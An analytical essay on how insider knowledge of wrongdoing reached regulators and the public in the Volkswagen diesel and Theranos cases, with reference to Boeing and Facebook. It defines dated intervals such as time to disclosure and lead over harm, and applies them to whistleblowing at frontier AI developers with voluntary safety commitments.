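# When insiders spoke: exposure timelines at Volkswagen, Theranos, Boeing and Facebook, and what they imply for AI developers

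## The dates that make up an exposure timeline

An exposure timeline is a dated record of how knowledge of wrongdoing spreads from people inside an organisation to everyone else. It starts when someone on the staff understands the wrongdoing and ends when the public finds out. Between those dates, it records the objections people raised at work and the first time anyone told an outsider. Prosecutors, congressional staff and reporters have pieced together much of this history for four corporate scandals of the past two decades.

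Volkswagen, the German carmaker, used cheating software to get its diesel cars through American emissions tests and hid it from regulators, as the U.S. Department of Justice set out in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. Theranos, a Californian start-up, sold blood tests while its two leaders knew, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*, that some of those tests did not give consistently accurate results. Boeing sold the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice and killed 346 people, after the company had brushed aside or only half dealt with its own employees' worries about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, as AirInsight (2020) reported from a congressional inquiry. Facebook had internal research on the harm its platforms did, and Frances Haugen, a former product manager, accused it of misleading investors and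 the public on the subject, a story that Cullen tells in *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*

These cases bear on whether employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would reveal a broken safety promise before or after the harm that the promise was meant to prevent. In all four scandals, a company told the public something that outsiders could not easily check and that some employees knew was false. AI developers are in a similar position because they test their models in-house and often use them there before release. Investigators have had years to read the emails and question staff in the older cases, whereas the AI disclosures begin only in 2023. However, all four scandals eventually came out, so they are weak evidence about those that never do. Volkswagen and Boeing also answered to agencies that could keep a product off the market,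 while much of what AI developers promise is voluntary.

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about testing, security, safeguards, safety resources or pausing. One example is the White House accord on "super intelligence", which leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. No court can enforce it, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but it now has deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed the auditor deadline would have broken its commitment, and its own staff would probably be the first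 to know. The companies also plan an independent board committee to review compliance, but they said only that they "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, so a breach would be hard to establish. Developers can also rewrite voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework". So it matters which wording was in force when the conduct took place.

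### Six terms and three intervals

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director who learned of the breach through the job. A university laboratory that measures a car's exhaust is not an insider, even if its results help expose the breach, and neither is a reporter who works out the truth from public filings.

A breach is conduct that breaks a law, a certified claim or a public promise made by the organisation. Scholars of whistleblowing usually also include conduct that is merely immoral. The narrower definition is more practical for dating, because the conduct can always be compared with a text. It fits Volkswagen well but fits Facebook less easily, since a company breaks no rule by studying the ill effects of its own product. At Facebook, the alleged breach is the gap between what the researchers had found and what the company told investors. Haugen filed eight complaints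 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets. According to the legal site Just Security, each one alleges misstatements or omissions of that sort.

The knowledge date is the earliest date at which a record shows that an employee understood the breach or its central fact. The definition includes the central fact because staff often understand what is happening well before anyone attaches a legal term to it. An engineer who knows that a car's software can recognise an emissions test knows the central fact, whether or not she has the Clean Air Act in mind. The person who eventually speaks up may have joined years after the first employee knew, so a long delay on the timeline does not mean that any one employee kept the secret for that long. Someone may also have known earlier without leaving a surviving record, so any interval counted from the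 knowledge date is a minimum.

An internal warning is an objection or report made inside the organisation. It often supplies the knowledge date too, because someone who objects to something in writing has shown that they understood it. An outside disclosure is the first time an insider tells a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider about the breach, and it can stay confidential for a long time. Public exposure is the date the breach is reported publicly.

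Three intervals come out of these dates:

- Time to disclosure runs from the knowledge date to the outside disclosure.
- Time to publication runs from the outside disclosure to public exposure. Where outsiders discover the breach by themselves, public exposure can come first and the number drops below zero.
- Lead over harm runs from the outside disclosure to the first harm. It is negative when harm came first.

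In an invented example, a company certifies that the fumes from its gas heater are within the legal limit. In month 0 its engineers find that the fumes exceed the limit. Sales begin in month 12, and the company plans to continue them until month 108. In month 48 one of the engineers tells the regulator. The regulator announces the problem in month 50, and sales stop at once. Time to disclosure is 48 months and time to publication is 2 months. Lead over harm is 12 minus 48, or minus 36 months, because people had been breathing the fumes for three years before any outsider heard of the problem.

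The engineer's disclosure came too late for the people who bought heaters in the three years before it, but it prevented 58 of the 96 months of sales the company had planned, or 60%. If sales are steady and every heater does the same damage, it also prevented about 60% of the total harm. A disclosure with a negative lead can therefore still be very useful, depending on how the harm is spread over time.

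### Three shapes of harm

The harm from the heater's fumes accumulates with each sale or day of use, as did the harm from Volkswagen's cars. The government alleged in its complaint that the cars at times emitted nitrogen oxides at more than 40 times the American standard. The company first installed the software in cars of the 2009 model year, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, and the pollution grew with every car sold. Inaccurate blood tests and a social network's effects on its users also do harm that accumulates. In the heater example, each further month of silence allows another month of sales, about 1% of the planned total, so speaking up can prevent some harm until the last sale. Even after sales stop, the heaters already in people's homes give off fumes until somebody repairs or replaces them.

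Now suppose that the fumes are harmless and the harm is a single explosion in month 30. The same disclosure in month 48 has a lead of minus 18 months, which looks better than minus 36, but it prevents nothing. The regulator in the example needs two months to act, so a disclosure in month 28 would have been just in time, while one in month 29 would have failed despite a positive lead of one month. Delaying disclosure until month 28 therefore does no harm, delaying it past month 28 loses the whole benefit, and any further delay changes nothing. A positive lead is enough only if it is at least as long as the time outsiders need to act.

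The engineer does not know that the explosion will come in month 30. To her, each month of silence carries some chance of disaster, and each month without one makes it easier to believe that the danger was exaggerated.

Single events can also repeat. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to the legal news service JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Because lead over harm is counted from the first harm, a disclosure between the crashes would have had a negative lead, but it might still have saved everyone on the second plane. A timeline for a case like this needs the date of each event.

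The remaining shape is harm that appears long after its cause. If the fumes make people ill ten years after they buy the heater, the first illness comes in month 132, two years after the planned end of sales, and the disclosure in month 48 has a lead over harm of plus 84 months. The share of harm prevented is still 60%, even though this lead is by far the best, because customers from 38 months of sales already have the heater and will fall ill on schedule unless doctors can use the warning to help them. When harm is delayed, the date of the cause is the one that counts, and a large positive lead can be badly misleading. Insiders are also harder to replace in such cases, since no outsider has patients or wreckage to investigate. They are in a weaker position too, because a manager can truthfully reply that nobody has been hurt. If a thief copied an AI model because its developer had neglected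 security, and put it to use a year later, the harm would be of this kind.

| Harm in the heater example | First harm | Lead over harm if the engineer speaks in month 48 | Share of harm prevented | Share prevented if she speaks in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes, from every heater sold | Month 12 | −36 months | 60% | 85% |
| One explosion | Month 30 | −18 months | None | All |
| Illness ten years after purchase | Month 132 | +84 months | 60% | 85% |

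### How to establish a knowledge date

Public exposure is easy to date because newspaper articles and official notices carry a date. Outside disclosures can usually be dated from a complaint or a letter. The knowledge date is harder to establish because it is a claim about what somebody knew, often years before anyone thought to ask. Five kinds of record can support such a claim, and some are more reliable than others.

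The strongest facts in a timeline are those a defendant has admitted in a guilty plea. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen "admits, agrees, and stipulates" that an attached Statement of Facts is true, and gives up the right to contradict it in any later proceeding, though it had every reason to deny those facts. An individual's plea can be just as useful. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, admitted in his plea that in about 2006 he and others began designing a diesel engine, soon realised that it could not satisfy both customers and the new American standards, and turned to software that would cheat the test. But lawyers on both sides negotiate these texts, and prosecutors need only enough facts to support the charges, so the absence of a name or an earlier date proves little. The date "about 2006" is also approximate.

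Documents from the time come next, and they can be more precise than a plea. An email has a date and an hour on it, and its author usually wrote it without a trial in mind. But somebody decided which papers to copy or release, and one anxious message may prove only that its author had a suspicion. It also helps to separate a document from the commentary around it. The main public record on Boeing, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), is the work of the committee's majority staff, who answered to its Democratic chair. Their description of the crashes as a "horrific culmination" of errors, which the committee quoted in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), is a judgement, but the internal Boeing messages they reproduce are evidence whether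 or not the reader agrees with it.

Testimony under oath can explain what a document meant to the people who wrote it, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. But people often misremember dates, and witnesses have reputations to protect. A witness's testimony about when she learned something is fairly good evidence, especially if the admission hurts her, but her testimony about what her manager knew is weaker.

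Charges in an indictment rank below all of these until a court has tested them. Prosecutors have normally seen many documents by the time they file charges, but an indictment gives only one side of the case. In its announcement of the Theranos charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) alleged that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, and Ramesh Balwani, the chief operating officer, knew by late 2014 that the company's expansion in Walgreens pharmacies had stalled. If proved, this would establish a knowledge date, but the announcement includes the standard reminder that an indictment "merely alleges" crimes and that defendants are presumed innocent. Charges can also change, and prosecutors replaced this indictment twice in July 2020.

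Juries later found both Holmes and Balwani guilty of fraud, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Theranos Chief Operating Officer Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani Found Guilty* records. A conviction is almost as good evidence as an admission, but only for the charges it covers. The jury that convicted Holmes of defrauding investors acquitted her on the counts concerning patients. A guilty verdict also does not confirm every date in an indictment, since jurors vote on counts, not on individual statements. A whistleblower's complaint to a regulator needs more caution than an indictment because no grand jury has reviewed it. In Haugen's case, that caution applies to the claim that Facebook deceived its investors, but much less to its researchers' findings, which appear in the internal documents she copied.

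Press reports from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence for a knowledge date, although they often fix the date of public exposure. A careful newspaper will know who its source is and may have seen documents it does not print, but its readers cannot tell how close the source was to the events or what the source wanted. Such reports can quickly become stronger evidence. *The Wall Street Journal* built its series on Facebook around an anonymous insider, and in the same autumn of 2021 Haugen named herself on television and testified to a Senate committee. Readers could then compare the articles with her testimony and documents. When records of different strength point to different dates, it is sensible to use the earliest date supported by an admission, a document or sworn testimony, and to mention an earlier one from unnamed sources as a possibility.

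## Volkswagen: objections from 2006, disclosure to a regulator in 2015

Volkswagen has admitted that employees knew about emissions-cheating software as early as 17 May 2006, when an engineer emailed colleagues in the engine development department about software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. The engineer called one of its functions "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that it served only to get a car through an emissions test, and warned them not to use it in its existing form in the diesel engine they were designing for the United States. Volkswagen accepted this account when it pleaded guilty, in the Statement of Facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The email is the first internal warning on record. The company went on to sell cars with software of this kind, and more than nine years passed before an insider told a regulator.

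The Statement of Facts binds Volkswagen, but it refers to managers by letter, from "Supervisor A" to "Supervisor F". The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* names six employees and adds many emails and meetings, but these are accusations. Although the jobs of several lettered managers match those of the defendants, Volkswagen's admission about "Supervisor A" is not a confession by the man prosecutors meant.

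### How the software recognised a test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate for each model year from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California issues its own through the California Air Resources Board. In its application, the manufacturer must describe and justify every device that adjusts the emissions controls. A device that weakens the controls in ordinary driving counts as a "defeat device", unless the official test covers the same conditions, the car needs it to prevent damage or an accident, or it only helps the engine start. The EPA does not certify cars that have a defeat device.

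The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers, a machine called a dynamometer, while the driver follows a pattern of speeds that regulators publish in advance. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that could recognise those patterns. When the car's movement fitted one of them, the car ran in what employees called "dyno" mode. Its exhaust treatment worked properly, and it met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that help to form smog. Otherwise the car ran in "street" mode, in which the treatment worked far less well and emissions rose, sometimes to 35 times the limit by Volkswagen's own admission. A regulator who tested the car only on rollers would have found nothing wrong. According to the indictment, the software went by names such as "acoustic function" and "switch logic" inside the company.

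Volkswagen regarded selling diesel cars to Americans as an important strategic goal. The American limits on nitrogen oxides were about to become much stricter, and every car had to meet them from the 2007 model year. James Liang admitted in his plea that the company could not meet these limits with a diesel that would sell, and Volkswagen's later plea supports this.

The trade-off is easier to see in the larger 3.0-litre engine, which Audi designed with its own cheat software. Audi's cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, and the software cut the dose on the road. A full dose would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, and more frequent refills between services. Audi's engineers thought the smaller boot and extra refills would make the cars harder to sell.

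### Objections inside the company

Several employees questioned the software during 2006. That autumn, junior engineers, backed by their own supervisors, took their objections to "Supervisor B", then in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November, after employees explained the software's purpose and design, Supervisor B decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen admitted all of this, but the indictment leaves out the meeting, and none of its six defendants was in charge of the brand's engine development at the time.

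In the same month, a Volkswagen employee asked for help from IAV, a Berlin engineering company half owned by Volkswagen. IAV later pleaded guilty too, admitting in its *Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice that one of its employees wrote the request for the software change on 10 November 2006. In February 2007, engineers from the two companies spent two days discussing whether they could still produce an engine that complied with the law. IAV's engineers also went on test drives in the United States to check that the cheat worked. By 2008 an IAV manager knew what the software was for and told his staff to carry on. These contractors were also insiders, but nothing in the plea suggests that any of them contacted a regulator.

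The project ran into technical trouble in 2007, and the team responsible for meeting the American standards disagreed over what to do. The disagreement culminated in a meeting on about 5 October, which Volkswagen admitted was contentious. "Supervisor C", who chaired it, authorised the project to continue, knowing that the cars could pass the American tests only with the software. Prosecutors alleged that the chairman was Jens Hadler, by then head of engine development for the brand, and that Richard Dorenkamp, who led the team designing the engine, argued for continuing while some of his colleagues objected.

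According to the Department of Justice's indictment, a draft presentation later that month included backup slides that described the device in engineering terms, and Hadler replied, "we shall please never present this anywhere". In November he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event to promote "green diesel". Volkswagen applied for its first certificate in April 2008. Sales, and the harm, began on about 1 July 2008. If one of the engineers had gone to the EPA straight after the meeting in November 2006, the agency would have had about 19 months to act before sales began.

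German newspapers reported two more warnings in September 2015, soon after the scandal broke. *Bild am Sonntag* reported that Bosch, which supplied the engine software, had written to Volkswagen in 2007 to say that using it in ordinary driving would be illegal. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* reported that a Volkswagen technician had warned about illegal emissions practices in 2011. Neither warning appears in Volkswagen's plea or in the indictment, so both remain unconfirmed. They would not change the knowledge date, since the email of May 2006 came first, but the Bosch letter would add another supplier to the companies whose staff knew before sales began.

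In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in "dyno" mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system more than it could stand for long. In about July 2012 they explained this to two senior managers in separate meetings, using a document that illustrated how the software worked. Both managers understood the software's purpose, and Volkswagen admitted that each told the engineers to destroy the document. Prosecutors identified the two as Heinz-Jakob Neusser, then head of engine development for the brand, and Bernd Gottweis, who was responsible for product safety.

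The engineers then changed the cheat so that cars started in "street" mode and switched to "dyno" mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked their superiors to decide, and "Supervisor A" approved the change in about April 2013. Volkswagen put the new software in new cars, and later in older ones during maintenance. It told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

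After each of these objections, a senior manager decided to continue. An engineer who disliked the software could ask for approval from higher up, get it, and perhaps feel that someone else was now responsible. As a result, more people learned of the breach, and as far as is known, none of them told an outsider for years.

### The road tests

The first serious challenge came from people who were not looking for cheating. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen's Diesel Deception* (2015) reports that European regulators wanted to know how diesel cars performed on American roads, because they expected the cars to run more cleanly under the stricter American rules. In February 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned a study from a laboratory at West Virginia University. The grant was only $70,000, according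 to a Qatar Tribune article based on interviews and internal documents.

The university team put portable measuring equipment in a rented 2012 Volkswagen Jetta, a 2013 Volkswagen Passat and a diesel BMW X5. Over seven weeks in the spring of 2013, they drove the cars around Los Angeles and up the west coast to Seattle. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The Passat emitted 10 to 20 times the limit according to Insurance Journal, or 5 to 18 times according to a Volkswagen memo cited by the Qatar Tribune. The BMW did better on the road than it had in the laboratory. The California Air Resources Board then tested the same Volkswagens on rollers at its own laboratory and found nothing unusual.

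These comparisons made the result hard to dismiss. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could be clean on the road and that the equipment could record this. The Volkswagens' exhaust treatment worked in the laboratory, so the question was why it stopped working on the road. But the researchers had tested only one car of each model, so a fault in an individual car was still possible, and they did not accuse Volkswagen of anything. They presented their findings at a conference in San Diego on 31 March 2014. In the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*, one of the people behind the tests recalled sending the results to Volkswagen and both regulators that May, and thought the company had missed its chance to fix the problem.

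Volkswagen's staff knew at once what the numbers meant. Oliver Schmidt ran the company's engineering and environmental office in Michigan, which dealt with American regulators. On 2 April 2014 he wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." An FBI agent quoted the email in the affidavit supporting Schmidt's arrest, which is the source for *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt* (Dinsmore, 2016). In May, Schmidt sent the head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary a risk analysis that put the possible penalty at up to $37,500 a car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or almost $19 billion at the lower number of cars.

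Gottweis summarised the results in a one-page report that aides put in a packet of weekend reading for Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive. Volkswagen accepts that Winterkorn received it but has argued there is no proof he read it. Meanwhile, engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and their managers decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

### California's questions

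The California Air Resources Board at first treated the readings as an engineering problem. Alberto Ayala, one of its senior officials, borrowed Volkswagens from their owners and had his staff test them. Volkswagen's representatives blamed the agency's calibration, the air pressure and the choice of route. Stanley Young, the agency's spokesman, told Kim and Kerley (2015), in *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*, that after each new explanation his colleagues returned to the laboratory and "kept on finding the same result".

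On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen's representatives gave the agency false reasons for the gap and proposed a recall to update the engine software. The two regulators accepted this and allowed the 2015 models to go on sale. Volkswagen updated about 280,000 cars, according to the Qatar Tribune. The cars polluted somewhat less afterwards but still broke the limit, and the update contained the new steering-wheel check, which made the cheat more effective.

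California's engineers tested cars after the recall and found in June 2015 that emissions rose after about 23 minutes of driving, one minute after the end of the standard test. They also noticed that the cars ran more cleanly cold than warm, Young told Insurance Journal, although emissions controls normally work best once an engine has warmed up. The agency shared its results with Volkswagen on 8 July and demanded to see the software code for the 2016 models, which were already leaving the factory. The EPA threatened to withhold the certificates that Volkswagen needed to sell those models.

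On about 27 July, employees briefed Volkswagen supervisors in Germany on the situation. How far up the company the knowledge went is still disputed. CleanTechnica's *FBI Arrests Volkswagen Exec Oliver Schmidt For Conspiracy To Defraud* (2017) reported the FBI's allegation that employees had told executive management about the device that month. The article took this to mean that the management board knew and chose to keep the secret. Volkswagen's plea mentions only "supervisors", a word that the Statement of Facts reserves for people below the board. Winterkorn said he did not learn of a defeat device until September.

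Schmidt and Stuart Johnson, his successor in Michigan, met Ayala on 5 August at a conference in Traverse City. They brought a thick binder of technical data and went through it for two hours. About a week later, Ayala's engineers told him that the contents were nonsense and that the only remaining explanation was a defeat device. He later said that nobody had used that term to him before.

### The disclosure in August 2015

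Volkswagen's managers still intended to deny it when they met the California agency again on about 19 August. Prosecutors alleged that on 17 August Schmidt passed on a manager's explanation that a colleague was being kept out of the meeting "so he would not have to consciously lie". Volkswagen admitted that on 18 August its supervisors approved a script that continued to conceal the device, in the hope of getting approval for the 2016 models.

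An employee ignored the script and told the agency about the device. *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that the *New York Times* reporter Jack Ewing identified him in his book as Johnson, and that Ayala confirmed there that Johnson was the first to tell the agency. Johnson made it clear that he was disobeying his superiors. Neither the plea agreement nor the indictment names the employee, and the published accounts disagree about when and where he spoke. In *Inside VW's campaign of trickery*, Ewing places the conversation at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California.

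| Account | Date in August 2015 | Place | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewing | 18 | Pacific Grove | Ayala |
| Department of Justice, Volkswagen's plea | "On or about" 19 | El Monte | California Air Resources Board |
| The Truth About Cars | Several days before 21 | Not given | Ayala |
| Insurance Journal | 21 | Pacific Grove | An EPA director and California officials |

These accounts probably describe more than one conversation. El Monte is near Los Angeles, about 300 miles from Pacific Grove, so a mistaken date cannot explain why the accounts name different places. Johnson may have told Ayala privately at the conference on 18 August, before a Volkswagen employee, perhaps not Johnson, confirmed it in the scheduled meeting the next day. The EPA official, Christopher Grundler, would then have heard on 21 August, a few minutes before he was due to give a speech. This sequence doesn't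 fit easily with Volkswagen's admission that the employee at El Monte was telling American regulators for the first time. The best date for the outside disclosure is 19 August, the date Volkswagen admitted, though 18 August is a likely alternative.

Johnson had been close to the cover-up. He had been Schmidt's deputy, had taken part in the October 2014 call, and had sat through the meeting with the binder two weeks earlier. Ewing told a trade newspaper that the documents gave the impression that Johnson "always felt queasy" about it. It is not clear when Johnson learned of the device, so he may have delayed much less than the company did. The Truth About Cars says he was "Cooperating Witness 1" in the criminal case, whom prosecutors agreed not to charge in the United States. This looks like a mistake, because Dinsmore places that witness in Volkswagen's engine development department, while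 Johnson ran the office that dealt with regulators.

Time to disclosure was therefore nine years and three months, counting from the email of May 2006. Lead over harm was minus seven years and seven weeks, because sales had begun in July 2008. Time to publication was only 30 days, as the EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September. Before that, on 3 September, Volkswagen made a formal admission to both regulators, when "Supervisor D" gave the false impression that he had not already known about the device.

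Some employees destroyed evidence during those 30 days. Volkswagen's American lawyers were preparing a legal hold, an order to staff to keep any records a court might request. An in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers on 27 August, and again on 31 August, that the order was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them. At least two employees asked their counterparts at IAV to delete files as well, and "Supervisor A" had his assistant throw away a hard drive that held managers' emails. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen recovered many of them and reported the destruction to prosecutors itself, but the lost files are another reason to treat the knowledge date as the latest plausible one.

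### What the disclosure changed

The EPA's notice ended sales of the 2.0-litre cars. By then, Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 cars with cheating software in the United States, including those with the larger engine. Capitol Weekly puts the 2016 settlement at $14.7 billion. Under it, American owners could sell their cars back or wait for a repair that regulators had approved. Part of the money went to projects to reduce pollution, and California expected about $423 million of it for such projects, according to the California Air Resources Board's *VW diesel vehicles emission defeat devices*.

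Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to three crimes. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.5 billion, and accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. Prosecutors gave it a discount for cooperating, but noted that it had not voluntarily disclosed its conduct. Volkswagen dismissed six employees and suspended eight. IAV paid $35 million, a sum that prosecutors had reduced to avoid endangering the firm. The cover-up probably cost Volkswagen far more than the original offence would have. According to the Qatar Tribune, the total cost passed $22 billion, and similar cases suggested that Volkswagen would have paid only hundreds of millions if it had been honest in the spring of 2014. Even in August 2015, when a law firm advised Volkswagen on the likely penalties, the largest fine regulators had imposed was $100 million, on Hyundai-Kia the previous November.

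American courts jailed two employees who pleaded guilty, James Liang for 40 months and Schmidt for seven years. Most of the other defendants were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States, and the German courts took much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced two to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the others suspended sentences, all subject to appeal. Winterkorn's own trial began in September 2024 and stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing.

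In England, the High Court ruled in 2020 that the software was a defeat device, and Volkswagen settled with about 91,000 owners for £193 million in 2022. The large diesel trial that opened there in October 2025 concerns other carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz and Ford, so the disclosure also seems to have led to closer scrutiny of the rest of the industry. But the first German prison sentences in the Volkswagen case came almost 19 years after the first objection, so an employee deciding whether to speak in 2006 could not have counted on quick justice.

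*Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimates that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. Bringing every affected car up to the standard by the end of 2016 would avert about 130 more early deaths. The estimates combine road-test measurements, sales figures and a model of how pollution spreads with published relations between death rates and the fine particles and ozone that nitrogen oxides form in the air.

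Europe had many more of these cars. Chossière and colleagues (2017), in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany*, applied similar methods to the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany. Their central estimate was 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the emissions of 2008 to 2015. They expected that bringing the cars within the limit by the end of 2017 would avert about 2,600 early deaths. Cars sold elsewhere in Europe would add to both figures.

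On these estimates, about two-thirds of the deaths in both the United States and Europe were still preventable when the breach became public, seven years after sales began. Unlike the invented gas heaters, most of the cars that would do the remaining damage had already been sold, so preventing those deaths depended on repairing the cars or taking them off the road. The estimates assume that every car met the limit by a certain date, which did not happen. American regulators approved the first repair only in January 2017, and only for a group of model year 2015 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB and U.S. EPA approve emissions modification for limited number of VW*. Outside North America, Volkswagen mostly offered software updates instead of buybacks. The share of deaths prevented was therefore probably well below two-thirds.

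### How much the insider added

The California Air Resources Board's *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen* credits the agency's technicians with bringing out the truth by questioning the company until it became clear that its story was incomplete. The agency has an obvious interest in this version, but the dates support it. Johnson confirmed what its engineers had concluded about a week earlier, that the cars contained a defeat device. They had already asked for the code and obtained a 2016 model to test, and the company could not sell that model without a certificate.

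The case of the 3.0-litre engine partly shows what would have happened without him, because nobody volunteered the truth about it in August. In March 2015, Audi employees had told California's regulator that these cars did not have the problem, and it had approved the 2016 models the next day. The EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with this engine as well on 2 November 2015, six weeks after its first notice. Volkswagen denied it the same day, but on 19 November, after questions from the EPA, Audi's representatives conceded that one of its undisclosed devices met the definition of a defeat device. So regulators could uncover a device of this kind without a confession, though it helped that they already knew what Volkswagen had done with its smaller engine.

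Johnson's disclosure may still have saved some time. The same regulators had accepted a false explanation in 2014 and let another model year go on sale, and the script of 18 August was an attempt to mislead them again. Volkswagen had been selling an average of about 6,800 affected cars a month, so a three-month delay would have added about 20,000 if the regulators had accepted another false explanation, though they were much less likely to do so than in 2014. A reasonable guess is that Johnson shortened the breach by weeks or a few months. He also spared the regulators an argument about whether the discrepancy was deliberate.

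The road tests did far more to expose the cheating. Without them, California would have had no reason to question cars that passed its own laboratory test, and Johnson would have had no suspicious regulator to confess to. The tests were also cheap, needing only a public road and a car that anyone could rent. Outsiders have no comparable way to test an AI model that a company uses only internally. Volkswagen engineers had objected in 2006, 2007 and 2013, but as far as the court records show, none of them took the objection outside the company. The one employee who did go to regulators went after they had worked out the answer.

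## Theranos: early complaints to regulators, and the press report that followed

In March 2014, about half a year after Theranos began selling blood tests to the public, an employee wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under a false name, describing what looked like cheating on a compulsory accuracy check. An official agreed that it sounded like a violation, and after a formal complaint in April the state alerted the federal agency that oversees laboratories. The public heard nothing for another 18 months, until *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 15 October 2015 that the company's technology did not work as advertised. Within a year of that report, Theranos had closed its laboratories. Regulators had an insider's account early in this case and did little with it, whereas at Volkswagen the insider spoke after regulators had worked out the problem themselves.

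### What Theranos sold

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She claimed it could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, collected in a tube about half an inch long that the company called a "nanotainer". Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients. In the autumn of 2013, Theranos began offering its tests in Walgreens pharmacies, most of them around Phoenix, Arizona.

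The Edison, a miniaturised testing machine, was the only device of its own that Theranos ever used on patients. It ran just twelve kinds of test, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Judge Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld the fraud convictions. The newspaper's report, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), gave a slightly higher count from a former senior employee, who said the Edison handled 15 kinds of test in December 2014. Theranos ran about 60 more on ordinary commercial machines after diluting the small samples, and about 130 on commercial machines with blood drawn from the arm in the usual way. The Edison therefore accounted for about 7% of the kinds of test Theranos offered. Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but declined to give its own.

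A few drops of blood were too little for a commercial machine, so staff diluted the samples to make up the volume. This lowered the concentration of whatever they were measuring, often below the machine's approved range. If a laboratory dilutes a sample tenfold, it has to multiply the reading by ten, along with any error in it.

A company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a testing machine to laboratories. Theranos kept the Edison for its own use, so it did not need FDA approval to start using it. The main federal safeguard was the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories but relies heavily on checks that the laboratories run themselves.

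### How a laboratory checks its own results

Before testing patients' samples, lab staff run a control, a sample of known concentration. They can go ahead if the reading falls within an acceptable range. Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos in 2013 straight from university, ran these controls on the Edison. She testified that about one in four failed, regardless of the test or device. Company documents shown to the jury confirmed that failures were frequent.

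The laboratory did not use a device that had just failed its control, but this gave patients little protection if all the devices gave widely scattered readings. If a quarter of controls fail for this reason, staff who switch to a second device after a failure will get a pass within two attempts about 94% of the time. The device that passes is no more reliable than the one that failed, and the patient gets a single reading from it.

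Tyler Shultz, a research engineer at Theranos, noticed a related problem in the company's validation reports, which are supposed to show that a test works before a laboratory offers it. When staff reran a test on the same blood, the results varied widely. According to KQED, he told the *Journal* that Theranos routinely left the outlying values out of the reports. In a hypothetical example, six readings of one vitamin D sample might be 19, 28, 30, 31, 33 and 45 units, with an average of 31 and a gap of 26 between the lowest and the highest. Without the 19 and the 45, the average hardly moves, but the gap shrinks to 5 and the test looks precise. A patient tested once would still have a one in three chance of getting one of the omitted values, and a doctor who saw the 19 might diagnose a deficiency.

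A laboratory can sometimes justify dropping a reading, for example when a technician has spilled part of the sample. Theranos's vice-president in charge of biostatistics justified it to Shultz by saying that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. Shultz had reason to doubt this, because when his team tested themselves for syphilis, more than 20% got a false positive, as he told Smith (2025) in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*. If a test with a 20% false-positive rate caught every real case, and one customer in a hundred had syphilis, 1,000 customers would get 10 correct positives and 198 false ones, so about 19 in every 20 people told they had the disease would not have it.

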